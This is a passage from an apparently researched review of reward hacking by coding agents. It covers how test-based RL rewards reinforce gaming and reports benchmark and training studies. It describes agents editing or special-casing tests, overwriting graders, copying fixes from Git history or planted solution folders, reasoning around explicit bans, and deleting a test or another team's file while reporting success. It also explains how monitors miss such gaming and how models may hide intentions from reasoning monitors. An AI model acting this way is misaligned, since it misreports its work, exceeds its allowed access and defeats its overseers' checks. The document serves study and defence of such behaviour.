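| Model | Patches with the weakness that passed | Patches without it that passed |
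|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 64% | 60% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 72% | 76% |
| DeepSeek-R | 64% | 66% |

The pass rates were almost the same, so a pass gave almost no information about whether a patch contained the weakness. A pass still gave some information about the original bug, which the tests were written to check. So p, the chance that wrong code passes, depends on what is wrong with the code. A suite can catch most mistakes in the behaviour it checks and miss nearly every security fault.

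For example, suppose an agent adds a line to the shop's shipping function that saves each customer's address in a file anyone can read. The function still returns the right fee for every order, so all the tests on fees pass. Testing a thousand more order totals wouldn't help, because those tests don't check what the function writes to the disk. Someone would have to realise that privacy matters here and write a test for it.

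Security tools also missed many of these patches. In the experiment by Przymus and colleagues, the code scanner CodeQL flagged none of the 51. GitHub Copilot's automatic review made security comments on 30, but showed only one of those as a high-confidence warning. The best filter for the bug reports caught 24. Trad and colleagues found that the scanner Semgrep flagged 32–40% of the patches that passed the tests despite containing a weakness. They also tested language models that assessed the bug report, the patch and the scanners' findings together. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was wrong in about a quarter of cases.

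## How does training on test results teach models to game them?

In training, a program turns each test result into a reward, and the reward changes how the model behaves on later tasks, including tasks with different tests.

### From test results to rewards

Reinforcement learning on code repeats one cycle thousands of times. The training program gives the model a task and samples several attempts, which differ because the model's output is partly random. It runs the tests on each attempt and gives a reward of 1 if the attempt passes and 0 if it fails. Then it adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make attempts with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

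The average is that of the group of attempts at the same task. In a widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), each attempt receives a score known as its advantage:

advantage = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ group's standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how much the rewards in the group vary. A positive advantage makes every step of the attempt more likely, from the first file the agent opened to the last line it wrote, because the reward doesn't show which step made the tests pass. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, notes that GRPO therefore amplifies whatever the grader accepts, including false passes.

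### Random errors mostly slow learning

Suppose first that the tests err at random. They pass any wrong program with probability p and reject any correct one with probability q, whatever the program looks like. A correct program then earns an average reward of 1 − q, and a wrong program earns p. The difference is

(1 − q) − p = 1 − p − q

With perfect tests, the gap in average reward between correct and wrong code is 1. If the tests pass 20% of wrong programs and reject 10% of correct ones, the gap shrinks to 0.7. Wrong code sometimes earns a reward, but correct code earns more on average, so training still moves the model towards correct code. The direction of training reverses only if the two error rates add up to more than 100%. For example, tests that passed 60% of wrong programs and rejected 50% of correct ones would give a gap of −0.1, and training on them would make the model worse.

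Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how this gap affects GRPO. Let w be the share of the model's attempts that are wrong, J the gap 1 − p − q, σ the standard deviation of the rewards and η the size of each training step. In a simplified model of training, w changes at the rate

dw/dt = −η × (J ÷ σ) × w² × (1 − w)²

If J is positive, w falls towards 0, and noise affects only how long that takes. If J is 0, w has no tendency to move. The rate is also 0 when every attempt is wrong (w = 1), because there is no correct attempt to reinforce. Rad and colleagues checked the prediction by training a small model, Qwen-2.5-3B, on Python tasks while flipping test results at random. Its accuracy on new tasks rose when J was positive and fell when J was negative.

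Real training stops long before w reaches 0, so slower learning can also mean a worse model. Gupta and Joshi report that the final score in these experiments was 20.8 without noise. At J = 0.3, it was 16.0 when most of the errors were false fails and 14.6 when most were false passes. The effect also varies between models. In another study they review, random flips on 40% of the questions lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on a maths benchmark by about 4 points, while Llama-3.1-8B collapsed at 30%, although the formula predicts only slower progress at that level.

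The rough estimates for SWE-bench Verified were a p of 44% and a q of 11–13% for strong agents. These errors are not random, because a weak test that accepts a certain wrong patch will accept it every time. If they were random, the gap would be about 0.44, and training on the benchmark's tests would still teach correct programming, but with less than half the signal.

### Why gaming raises the false-pass rate

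The value of p is an average over the wrong programs that a model writes, and training changes which programs those are. Suppose that honest mistakes pass the tests 10% of the time and gamed attempts always pass. If g is the share of wrong attempts that are gamed, then

p = 0.1 × (1 − g) + 1 × g

With q fixed at 0.1, the gap between correct and wrong code changes as follows:

| Share of wrong attempts that are gamed | False-pass rate p | Gap 1 − p − q |
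|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 0.80 |
| 50% | 55% | 0.35 |
| 90% | 91% | −0.01 |

The tests are the same in all three rows. From the start, a gamed attempt earns 1 on average, a correct one 0.9 and an honest mistake 0.1, so if the model ever tries gaming, training will reinforce it more than correct code. Someone who measured the tests before training would miss this, because they would find a p of 10% and expect the tests to work well.

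Even if tests never failed correct solutions, a gamed solution that always passes would earn the same reward as a correct one. In Rad and colleagues' model of training, when several kinds of correct solution earn the same reward, the kind that was most common at the start crowds out the others. By the same logic, gamed solutions should crowd out correct ones on any task where the coding model finds them more often.

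Tests that reject every correct solution are even worse, because q is then 1 and only wrong code can earn a reward. *Simulated Users & Sad AIs* cites a benchmark of expert-written problems in which the research group Epoch found errors in about a third of the official solutions. A model trained on the faulty problems could have earned a reward only by getting around the grader. The overly strict tests that OpenAI found in coding benchmarks would create the same incentive in training.

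### One gamed attempt among sixteen

Suppose the online shop wants a function that packs any order into the fewest boxes, and the tests check three orders. The model makes 16 attempts, none of them correct. Fifteen fail the tests. The other special-cases the tests by recognising the three orders and returning stored answers, so it passes even though it can't pack any other order.

The mean reward is 1/16 = 0.0625, and the standard deviation is √(1/16 × 15/16) ≈ 0.242. The gamed attempt's advantage is (1 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ +3.87, and each of the others gets (0 − 0.0625) ÷ 0.242 ≈ −0.26. Training therefore makes the gamed attempt more likely and the other 15 less likely, even if one of them was a single line away from working.

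| Attempts that pass, out of 16 | Advantage of each pass | Advantage of each fail |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| 1 gamed | +3.87 | −0.26 |
| 1 gamed, 1 correct | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 1 gamed, 8 correct | +0.88 | −1.13 |

Training therefore reinforces gaming most strongly on hard tasks. If eight other attempts are correct, the gamed attempt is reinforced less than a quarter as strongly as when it is the only one that passes, and the eight correct attempts are reinforced too. If no attempt passes, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task until one does, whether by solving the task or by gaming the tests.

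A single update changes a model only slightly, so the model learns a trick mainly if it keeps working on later tasks. Stored answers for three orders are useless on other tasks, but looking for the tests and copying their answers could work on thousands.

### Experiments with flawed graders

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in a grader to see which ones a model would learn to exploit. The tasks were sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, for which the researchers knew the right answer. They rewarded the model using the flawed grader and measured its real accuracy with a correct one.

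One flawed grader accepted answers that were only close to correct. Its false-pass rate rose to nearly 1 by about the 50th training step. Almost every attempt then earned a reward, so the groups of attempts no longer contained differences in reward for the model to learn from, and accuracy levelled off below what training with a correct grader achieved.

Other graders accepted any answer that contained a particular word. When the word was "Certainly", the model learned to open with it and still did most of the arithmetic properly, though accuracy stalled at 64.3%, according to Gupta and Joshi. When the word was "python", the model learned to write something resembling a Python program, which nobody ran, followed by an arbitrary number. Its accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct grader. Egashira and colleagues found that accuracy can collapse this way even if the false-pass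 rate starts very low, so an audit before training could miss the danger.

Consistent false fails did less harm. When the grader rejected correct answers in one common format, the model stopped using that format and eventually reached a similar accuracy.

Flaws that occur naturally in test suites may be harder to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) trained a small coding model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, on 250 short Python exercises from the MBPP collection. One version of the training based the reward on the original tests, about 3 per exercise, and the other used about 105 generated tests per exercise. Everything else was the same, and each version ran five times for 400 steps.

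The weak tests inflated the reward by 8.37 percentage points. But on exercises kept out of training, the model trained on weak tests finished only 0.20 points behind the other model, with a statistical upper bound of 0.75 points on that gap. False passes were as common in the first training steps as later, and the untrained model already produced the same wrong outputs. Training on weak tests rewarded mistakes the model was already making but did not teach it to make more of them. False passes did not increase in two other small models either.

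The two studies are compatible. If a word earns a reward on every sum, a model can learn the trick once and use it everywhere, but the gaps in MBPP's tests differ from exercise to exercise. Zhang also limits the conclusion to short training of models with 1 to 1.5 billion parameters. A larger model that can inspect a whole project has many more ways to find a general trick.

### When the model can reach the grader

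A model can learn to game tests by changing the grader. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment by Wu and Tang in which a small model, Phi-4-mini, could overwrite the program that evaluated its code. Its first tries at overwriting the program failed and it went back to ordinary programming, but later tries succeeded. By the end, it gamed the evaluation in 99.9% of attempts and solved 1.2% of the problems.

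In a study by Khalifa and colleagues, also in the review, only two of eight models learned to game their tests through reinforcement learning alone. The researchers also had six models imitate example solutions before reinforcement learning, and 1.2% of those examples contained gaming. Two of the six, both from the Qwen family, began gaming within 100 steps, and their real performance collapsed. Llama-3.1-8B gamed little or not at all.

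*Investigating reward hacking* reports that EleutherAI, a research group, also had difficulty getting Qwen 3 models to learn gaming through reinforcement learning, using about 750 coding problems it had built with 26 types of exploit. The group suspects that these models tend not to carry the habit from one problem to the next, whereas OpenAI's open gpt-oss models do so more readily after imitating examples. In IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave*, by contrast, models learned to exploit the flaws in all four scenarios without being told to cheat. In one scenario, they had to submit code together with other data, and they altered a score field instead of solving the task. An easily accessible score field is a much simpler target than most of the flaws in a real test suite, which may explain part of the difference.

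### What developers have seen in training

Developers began to encounter reward hacking in language models as they turned to reinforcement learning for work such as software development, according to NIST, the US standards institute. *LFM2.5-24B-A2B* (October 2026), by Liquid AI, a company that makes small models for phones and laptops, briefly describes one case. During one stage of its training, a model with 24 billion parameters searched for finished answers in the project's Git history (the record of past changes) and on public sites such as GitHub. It also worked out that it was running in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment. The company writes that this behaviour seems to have emerged by itself but may reflect similar patterns in the training data. It gives no rates, so the account shows that the behaviour occurs in commercial training but not how often.

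*Maco-RL* (2026) describes nearly the same behavior in another model, which retrieved the published fix for a Django task from the Git history. In other tasks, it copied the missing code from a build folder or from a second copy of the source. These cases occurred both in training and in later benchmark runs.

Better tests would not catch a copied fix, because it is usually correct code. The attempt still earns a full reward, so training reinforces searching for the answer. Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, argues that leading models learned this shortcut from training environments that leaked answers. Nearly every model tested still searched for answers in a sealed environment that contained none, mostly on the hardest problems. That fits the arithmetic of the 16 attempts, where a shortcut gains most when honest attempts fail. But Gui studied finished models, not their training, so the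 explanation remains an inference.

### From gaming tests to other misconduct

In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues published an Anthropic study of reward hacking in the kind of environments the company uses to train its own models. Its central finding was that a model that learns to game coding tests can become misaligned more broadly, acting against its developers' intentions in situations that have nothing to do with tests.

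*(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* is a partial replication by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models. Its coding environments allow the same three kinds of gaming as Anthropic's. A model can return an object that counts as equal to any expected answer, end the program before the tests check anything, or alter the report of the results. The replication reproduced some of the spread from gaming tests to other misaligned behavior, in environments that no company used for a commercial model.

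All three methods are plainly cheating, whereas the wrong programs that passed MBPP's tests read as honest attempts, as Zhang points out. Zhang suggests that the wider misalignment depends on the model learning to cheat. On that view, rewarding obvious cheating teaches a model that cheating is what its training is for, and not just a bug, as rewarding an honest mistake would. Zhang's experiment did not test this idea.

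### Stronger tests and sealed environments

The most direct remedy is to fix the flaws in the tests that models exploit. A check that takes little compute can show which tests to fix first. Before training, Zhang sampled 16 solutions per exercise from the untrained model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the larger set. These counts predicted which exercises would reward false passes during training (correlation 0.80). Gupta and Joshi report that repairing the 18 worst test suites removed about half of the problem.

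Although using the larger test set removed the inflated rewards, it added almost nothing to the model's performance on new exercises. About half of the rewarded programs that failed the larger set were actually wrong, so part of the apparent improvement in the tests was not real. Stronger tests can also be wrong. In an audit of training environments covered by the review, 61.9% of the repair tests written by a language model were defective and rejected the reference patch. Such tests replace false passes with false fails. Another approach is to train the test writer. Mohsin, Kim and colleagues (2026) did this in *Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* and more than halved the rate at which an agent's tests accepted wrong repairs.

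Developers can guard against copied answers and altered tests by sealing the environment. *Maco-RL* deleted the Git history that exposed fixes, along with build files and spare copies of the source. It also kept the protected test files separate and restored them before grading, so that an agent's changes to them couldn't affect the score. Liquid AI tightened its sandboxes too, but neither published a comparison of gaming before and after. In a benchmark of agents that use tools, hardening the graders cut exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without reducing the share of tasks solved, but the benchmark tested finished models, not models in training. Securing environments also takes separate work for each one.

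Occasional correct grades offer only limited protection against a flawed grader. Egashira and colleagues alternated their flawed grader with a correct one. According to Gupta and Joshi, a correct grade on every tenth step turned a permanent stall into a delay, but preventing collapse required one on every second step. Even then, the model kept producing the word that triggered the flaw. For a coding model, correctly grading every second step might require engineers to review half of the training attempts.

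### Penalties for detected gaming

A developer can instead leave the flaw in place and have a monitor, often another language model, look for attempts that exploit it. The developer can then screen out the attempts it catches or penalize them. If the monitor catches the gamed attempt in the box-packing example, screening removes it from the group. That leaves 15 equal rewards of 0, so the group pushes the model neither toward gaming nor away from it. A penalty gives the gamed attempt a reward of −1, which makes its advantage −3.87 and that of each honest failure +0.26, so training pushes the model away from gaming.

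The same arithmetic shows how the monitor's mistakes distort training. If the monitor wrongly penalises the only correct attempt in a group, that attempt's advantage is −3.87. If it misses the gamed attempt, the advantage is +3.87 as before, and training then favours the kind of gaming that the monitor can't detect. In experiments comparing the two methods, penalties reduced gaming more than screening did, but with an inaccurate monitor they also did more damage to the model's programming, and some models learned to exploit the monitor's flaws.

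Monitors are far from accurate on subtle cases. Gupta and Joshi describe a detector scored on both finding gaming and avoiding false alarms. Its combined score rose from 0.45 to 0.63 out of 1 when it could compare ten attempts at once, but the score stayed between 0 and 0.4 on gaming that shows only in what the code means.

Reading a model's reasoning can give a monitor much more evidence of gaming. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), an overview from a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, quotes a model that wrote: "We can circumvent verify to always return true." The overview cites March 2025 research by Baker and colleagues at OpenAI on monitoring such reasoning during coding tasks. They also describe the main danger, which they call obfuscation. If training penalises a model for reasoning that mentions gaming, the model may stop writing down its intentions but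 continue gaming. The developer then loses the evidence that made the monitor useful. This is a strong argument for using the reasoning to find and repair faulty tasks, and for keeping it out of the reward.

Wu and Tang identified a pattern of activity inside the model associated with taking shortcuts and, during training, reduced the advantage of attempts in which it was strong. In Phi-4-mini, this cut gaming from 99.9% to 24.9% of attempts and raised the share of problems solved from 1.2% to 12.0%. The experiment involved only one exploit. Models have learned to game evaluations without showing it in their written reasoning, and nobody has ruled out that they could also learn to do so without producing this pattern.

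### Changing what the model is told

The remaining approach is to change the instructions and leave the rewards alone. In inoculation prompting, the training instructions permit the model to exploit the tests, in the hope that it will learn to do so as a response to permission and behave normally without it. If the instructions instead forbade gaming while it still earned a reward, training would also reward disobedience.

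The Anthropic study gives good evidence that the method can prevent gaming from spreading into broader misconduct, even when the model keeps gaming its tests. The evidence that it reduces gaming itself is weaker. Other experiments found a modest benefit that varied a lot from run to run and came with some loss of programming performance. These results don't conflict, because the method aims to change what the model learns from gaming. A developer who wants test results they can trust still has to stop the gaming.

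Instructions apply to one session, and some researchers have tried to change a model's beliefs more permanently by training it on invented documents. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026), the researchers began with seven statements, such as that passing tests through shortcuts is misaligned behaviour. A language model proposed 50 types of document for each statement and ten ideas for each type, then wrote the documents. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that training on invented documents did not protect a model from the misalignment that follows reward hacking.

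An instruction can also give the model an honest alternative to gaming the tests. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026), a study of models trained to have a particular character, instructs the model in one set of coding tasks to stop if it finds flawed tests and explain why they are wrong. In ordinary training, that answer would get a reward of 0, the same as a failed attempt and less than a gamed one. A developer could reward it, but would need an independent check that the tests are wrong. Otherwise, a model could get the reward by blaming the tests for every hard task.

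## How often do current agents game their tests?

The measured rate of gaming varies widely between benchmarks, even for the same model. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2 on three benchmarks. The models gamed 78–100% of tasks when they could pass the tests only by violating the specification. When a copy of the solution and the tests was within reach, they opened one or both in 12–25% of tasks, even after a general warning. On programming problems in a setting that made cheating easy, they gamed at most 2% of tasks. The ranking of the models also changed, with GLM-5.2 gaming most often when the solution was within reach and least often when the tests were impossible to pass honestly.

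Each design creates a different temptation and counts a different act, so a rate means little without the method behind it.

### Tests that contradict the specification

*ImpossibleBench* (2025), by Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, gives agents tasks whose tests no correct program can pass. The researchers took tasks from SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, a collection of short programming problems, and had Claude Sonnet 4 change the tests to contradict the specification. For the online shop, this would mean changing `assert shipping_fee(20) == 5` to `assert shipping_fee(20) == 6` while the rule still sets the fee at 5 euros. One version of each task has a single wrong value like this, and the other keeps the correct test but adds a second one that requires a different result for the same input.

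The main instructions tell the agent to follow the specification and report flawed tests, so any pass breaks them, and nobody has to judge what the agent intended. For SWE-bench, the researchers also confirmed that both the developers' fix and the unchanged code failed the altered tests. They did not check this for LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

Agents could read and edit the tests and submit up to ten times. GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one wrong value, and four other models passed between 39% and 70%. GPT-5 passed only 2.9% of the short problems with one wrong value.

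Some agents edited the tests, which the instructions forbade. Others wrote code that recognised the tested inputs, changed how the program compares values, or made a function's answer depend on how many times it had been called. The Claude models and Qwen3-Coder mostly edited tests, while GPT-5 and o3 used all four methods. Making the tests read-only therefore helped most with models like Claude Opus 4.1. Hiding the tests brought the pass rate close to zero for all the models, but it also lowered their scores on the original tasks.

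On the short problems, how often agents gamed the tests depended heavily on the wording of the instructions. The researchers tried four versions on tasks with contradictory tests. Under the two loosest, GPT-5 and o3 both gamed more than 85% of tasks, and GPT-5 reached 92%. The strictest version told the agent to stop and explain the flaw if it found a flawed test, and not to write code to fit that test. Under this version, GPT-5's rate fell to 1% and o3's to 33%.

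The rates stayed above 85% even in the loose version that asked only for code that followed the specification and for unmodified tests. The other loose version also asked the agent to "pass all tests", so gaming them can look like following instructions. Neither version included instructions for cases where the tests and the specification disagreed.

Strict instructions helped much less in larger projects. On SWE-bench tasks with contradictory tests, they lowered GPT-5's gaming rate from 66% to 54% and Claude Opus 4.1's from 55% to 50%. In a project with many files, a developer can't count on a drop like the one from 92% to 1%.

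Gaming was also harder to detect on SWE-bench, where language models acting as monitors caught 42–65% of gamed attempts, compared with 86–89% on the short problems. This is presumably because an edit that games a test looks more like an ordinary repair in a large project. These results are from 2025, and both agents and monitors have since improved. However, Roth and colleagues measured rates of 78–100% on four newer models, which suggests that greater capability alone hasn't reduced this kind of gaming.

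### Hidden tests of larger programs

Contradictory tests are artificial, and most real test suites are merely incomplete. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) has agents build 30 complete programs, from a file reader of about 1,500 lines to an operating system kernel of about 110,000. The visible tests check each feature separately, and the hidden tests combine the same features. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test does both in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, so a correct program passes both sets.

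The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but the evaluation gap, measured here for each program as the share of visible tests passed minus the share of hidden tests passed, grew with program size. The 90th percentile of the gap, which only a tenth of runs exceed, rose by about 27 percentage points with each tenfold increase in code. The largest gap was 21 points for programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points for those over 25,000, which means that a program passed every visible test and no hidden ones. Program size accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap.

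Zhao and colleagues call this difference the "reward hacking gap", a broader label than their own inspection of the code supports. They did find a blatant case, in which Codex had to write a compiler (a program that translates source code into instructions a computer can run) and instead produced a table of stored outputs for the visible tests. The table passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The program that managed the run chose between attempts by their scores on the visible tests, so it kept the table instead of the compiler.

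Such exploits were rare. Far more often, the agent built features that worked separately but not together. One database passed all its visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones because its parts didn't share the information they needed. Zhao and colleagues describe this as a natural result of working through one feature at a time, not as deliberate gaming.

Weaker models also had larger gaps, which we would expect if the cause were mostly a lack of skill. Adding combined tests to the visible set reduced the gap for the database from 35 points to 9, but increased it by 25 points for the C compiler. It seems the agents could fix some combinations once they saw them fail, but not others. They also had only 10 minutes for each step, or 20 for compilers, which may have hurt the largest programs most. SpecBench is good evidence that visible test passes overstate the quality of large programs,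 but weak evidence about how often agents game the tests.

### A working demo without the library

Some gaming would also get past hidden tests. In *Building to the Test*, Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz (2026) asked agents to rebuild an interactive data table in a different web framework, as a library (code that other programs can reuse). A library does nothing visible until a program uses it, so a suite of 222 tests checked the table's behaviour by operating it in a demonstration page.

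The researchers ran GitHub Copilot's command-line agent 18 times, nine with Claude Opus 4.7 and nine with GPT-5.5. In six runs, the agents had no access to the tests. In the other twelve, they could run the tests and see each test's name and result, but not its code. Half of those twelve runs included a reminder that the tests were a development aid and not the goal.

Without access to the tests, all six runs produced real but unfinished libraries, which passed between 148 and 189 tests. With access, eleven of the twelve runs passed 221 or 222. The agent in the remaining run never ran the suite and wrote a real library that passed 161.

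In seven of the eleven high-scoring runs, the demonstration page did work that the library should have done. Ma and colleagues looked at four functions: selecting rows, sorting, resizing columns and moving around the table by keyboard. Sometimes the library had no working version of a function, or had one that the page never used. To confirm this, the researchers disabled the library's code and reran the tests. In one GPT-5.5 run, all 29 column-resizing tests still passed with the library's resizing code disabled. When they disabled the resizing code in a library that its page did use, 12 of the 29 tests failed.

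The page worked, so more tests of it wouldn't have exposed the problem. The test suite didn't check whether anyone else could reuse the code behind the page. In one run, the agent reported that it had implemented sorting, selection and resizing for the requested library, but it had delivered a single 1,758-line file and no library.

The agents made the tests pass without doing what the task asked. Ma and colleagues say this is neither cheating nor reward hacking, because the tests were accurate and the agents couldn't see the test code. Their wording is reasonable if cheating requires a flawed test or an intention to deceive, but a user who wanted a library still didn't get one. Lack of skill doesn't fully explain the behavior, since both models wrote real libraries when they had no tests to satisfy.

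With only one task and 18 runs, the study can't show how common the problem is. It occurred in five of six GPT-5.5 runs with access to the tests and two of six Claude runs. Claude did it only in runs without the reminder about the purpose of the tests, while GPT-5.5 also did it in two of its three runs with the reminder.

### Planted solutions

Roth and colleagues studied a different kind of gaming, in which an agent looks at the answers. They added a folder with the reference solution and the tests to each of the 89 jobs in Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of practical command-line work such as recovering a damaged database. A monitoring program recorded every time something opened those files, so the researchers could detect access without interpreting the agent's behaviour.

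The experiment covered five models under five sets of instructions, with one attempt per job. The table shows the share of attempts in which the agent opened the planted files.

| Model | No warning | Avoid unintended solutions | Don't exploit a possible leak | Don't open solutions or tests | Don't read this folder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 34.5% | 15.9% | 5.7% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 30.7% | 17.4% | 2.3% | 1.1% | 0% |
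| Kimi K3 | 22.7% | 11.8% | 2.3% | 0% | 0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.9% | 25.0% | 5.7% | 3.4% | 4.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 47.7% | 59.8% | 52.3% | 7.0% | 16.3% |

The first column is the hardest to interpret. Roth and colleagues describe a note in the folder that tells agents to stay out, but the text they print only explains what the files are for. An agent that hasn't been warned may open the files thinking they are part of the job. In one such attempt, Claude Opus 5 matched its program to the solution it had found, but it disclosed this to the user and offered to start again without it.

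That excuse is weaker after a warning. Roth and colleagues regard the general warning (second column) as the most realistic condition, because developers can forbid cheating in general but can't name a leak they don't know about. The general warning roughly halved the cheating rate for four of the models, and more specific warnings nearly eliminated it. Gemini's rate rose after the general warning, but chance could explain the increase because each condition had fewer than 90 attempts. Its 16.3% rate under a direct ban is harder to dismiss. In one attempt under the same ban, GLM-5.2 reasoned that the instruction forbade reading the files but not running them.

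These rates count only the planted exploit, so Roth and colleagues call them a lower bound on gaming. They may also include some innocent cases, because an agent that searches a whole project for a word can open a file without looking for answers. Gemini described one of its own file reads as accidental.

### Reading the transcripts

When researchers have planted nothing, they can look for gaming in transcripts, which record what an agent wrote and which commands it ran. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared three ways to detect gaming on LiveCodeBench problems where agents could easily store answers or edit the tests. A language model that judged the agents' work was highly effective in clear cases, and hidden tests added very little. The third method, a check for edited test files, can only catch agents that edit them. Roth and colleagues later measured a gaming rate of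 at most 2% on this benchmark.

Gui used transcripts to study how often agents tried to find an answer instead of working it out. Nine models each tried 20 tasks three times, drawn from the Linux kernel, the video software FFmpeg and the compiler project LLVM. Gui chose tasks that models sometimes solved and sometimes failed. The sealed environment held no answers, so the count measures only how often agents looked for one.

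Gui sorted the searches by how far they went beyond normal work. In the mildest, the agent looked for later versions of the project on the internet or in the project's recorded history. In more serious ones, it searched deleted material in the project's internal storage. In the most serious, it searched the rest of the computer, outside the project, for another copy of the code or the tests.

The models differed widely. In a subset of ten tasks, MiniMax M3.1 Flash made at least one such search in nine, and Kimi K2.7 did so in one. Claude Opus 4.8 had one flagged case across all 20 tasks, in which it looked up installed packages while repairing a build failure. Gui considers this ordinary engineering. Gui could not test the GPT models because they didn't work with the software that ran the agents.

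Some of the other flagged searches may also be innocent. The categories include listing installed libraries and system files, which a Linux kernel programmer might do for good reasons. The agents could read the code but not change it, so they had fewer ways to make progress than usual. In describing the instructions, Gui mentions no ban on looking for a published fix.

The written reasoning reveals more than the commands do. In one attempt, a DeepSeek model wrote that benchmarks often start from an old copy of a project and that the fix might still be in the storage. It then searched the storage, the network and the disk for the existing fix.

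### Wider tests and real sessions

Two recent measurements cover more kinds of misconduct, so they are useful for judging agents in general but less precise about tests. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests from the security company Gray Swan, reports how often 20 models cheated on ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios. According to Faisal's *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (2026), the scenarios use 11 environments, and each variant is repeated five times.

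GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest cheating rate, at 0.8% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 models in 8.0% to 19.5%, and four models with downloadable weights in 16.6% to 44.1%. Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. Small differences mean little, since the error range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, but the gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be noise.

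Some of this cheating doesn't involve tests or even writing code. In one scenario Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in storage shared by several software teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and didn't report it. Gray Swan counts that as reward hacking because the agent reached its goal by causing harm. A rate of 0.8% therefore doesn't mean that GPT-6.2 Astra games 0.8% of its unit tests.

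Real sessions lack the artificial temptations of a benchmark. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) reports an analysis of 8,600 real sessions by the research organisation Transluce. A language model judged each transcript against detailed criteria for overselling, such as declaring unfinished work complete, and for weakening monitoring or review without the user's permission. The model marked a case as severe if the behaviour was blatant or had serious consequences.

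| Source of sessions | Severe overselling | Severe weakening of review |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-chat, a public collection | 1.8% | 1.9% |
| Transluce's own work | 0.1% | 0.0% |

Transluce's summary figure of about 2% for each behaviour holds only for the public collection. Across both sources, the rate of severe overselling was about 1%. The results don't show why Transluce's own sessions had so few cases. The models handled different, non-random sets of sessions, so the data can't show which one behaves best.

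One of the severe cases clearly involves tests. An agent had to convert a project's tests to a new way of saving work. When it couldn't convert one of them, it deleted that test and reported that the conversion was complete. Many other cases had nothing to do with tests, and the analysis left out milder cases, so the 1–2% figure is not an estimate of test gaming. The figure also covers all sessions, including the many in which the agent could simply do the job, whereas most of the benchmarks give the agent a shortcut every time.

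### Difficulty and instructions

Agents game tests more often when the task is hard to solve honestly. Roth and colleagues found that agents opened the planted files more often on tasks that models took longer to solve properly. In Gui's study, the two tasks where no model searched for an answer had some of the most consistent results, which Gui takes as a sign that they were easier.

The studies disagree about when gaming begins. Gui describes agents that try the problem honestly and start looking for answers when they get stuck. Roth and colleagues found that half of the agents that opened the planted files had done so within the first quarter of the attempt. The difference probably comes from the settings. In Roth's, an agent that lists the files at the start of a job will notice a folder of solutions, whereas Gui's agents had to search for answers. A monitor that watches agents only after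 repeated failures would miss many of the early cases.

Instructions reduce gaming, and specific ones usually work better than general ones. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) found the same pattern in cybersecurity exercises, where an agent has to break into a practice system and retrieve hidden text. Across 22 models, the cheating rate fell from 33.0% with no instruction about cheating to 8.5% with a list of forbidden behaviours and a threat of automatic failure. The agents that still cheated relied less on web searches and more on probing the systems that ran the exercise. Four models cheated more after a warning, but each had only 23 attempts per set of instructions, so some of those increases may be due to chance.

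### A teammate's accepted shortcut

Agents increasingly work in groups and read each other's code, which can undo the effect of a clear rule. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents on problems from ImpossibleBench, each of which had one wrong test. The instructions banned altering the tests or writing special code for their inputs, but let agents stop and explain the problem instead.

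Working alone, GPT-5.6 Luna broke the rule in 7% of attempts. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of each member's code, marked "accepted" if it passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise. In the first round, with the record still empty, 33% cheated. The main reason was one sentence in the team's instructions, which said that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When single agents read that sentence, 30 of 68 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who saw an empty record but not the sentence.

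In later rounds, 94% of agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. That comparison exaggerates the teammate's influence because the cheats weren't assigned at random, and when one agent cheats on a problem, the next may cheat on it even without seeing the first one do it. Vaid's later experiments used planted cheats, which makes their comparison fairer.

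| Model | No accepted cheat in the record | One | Three |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

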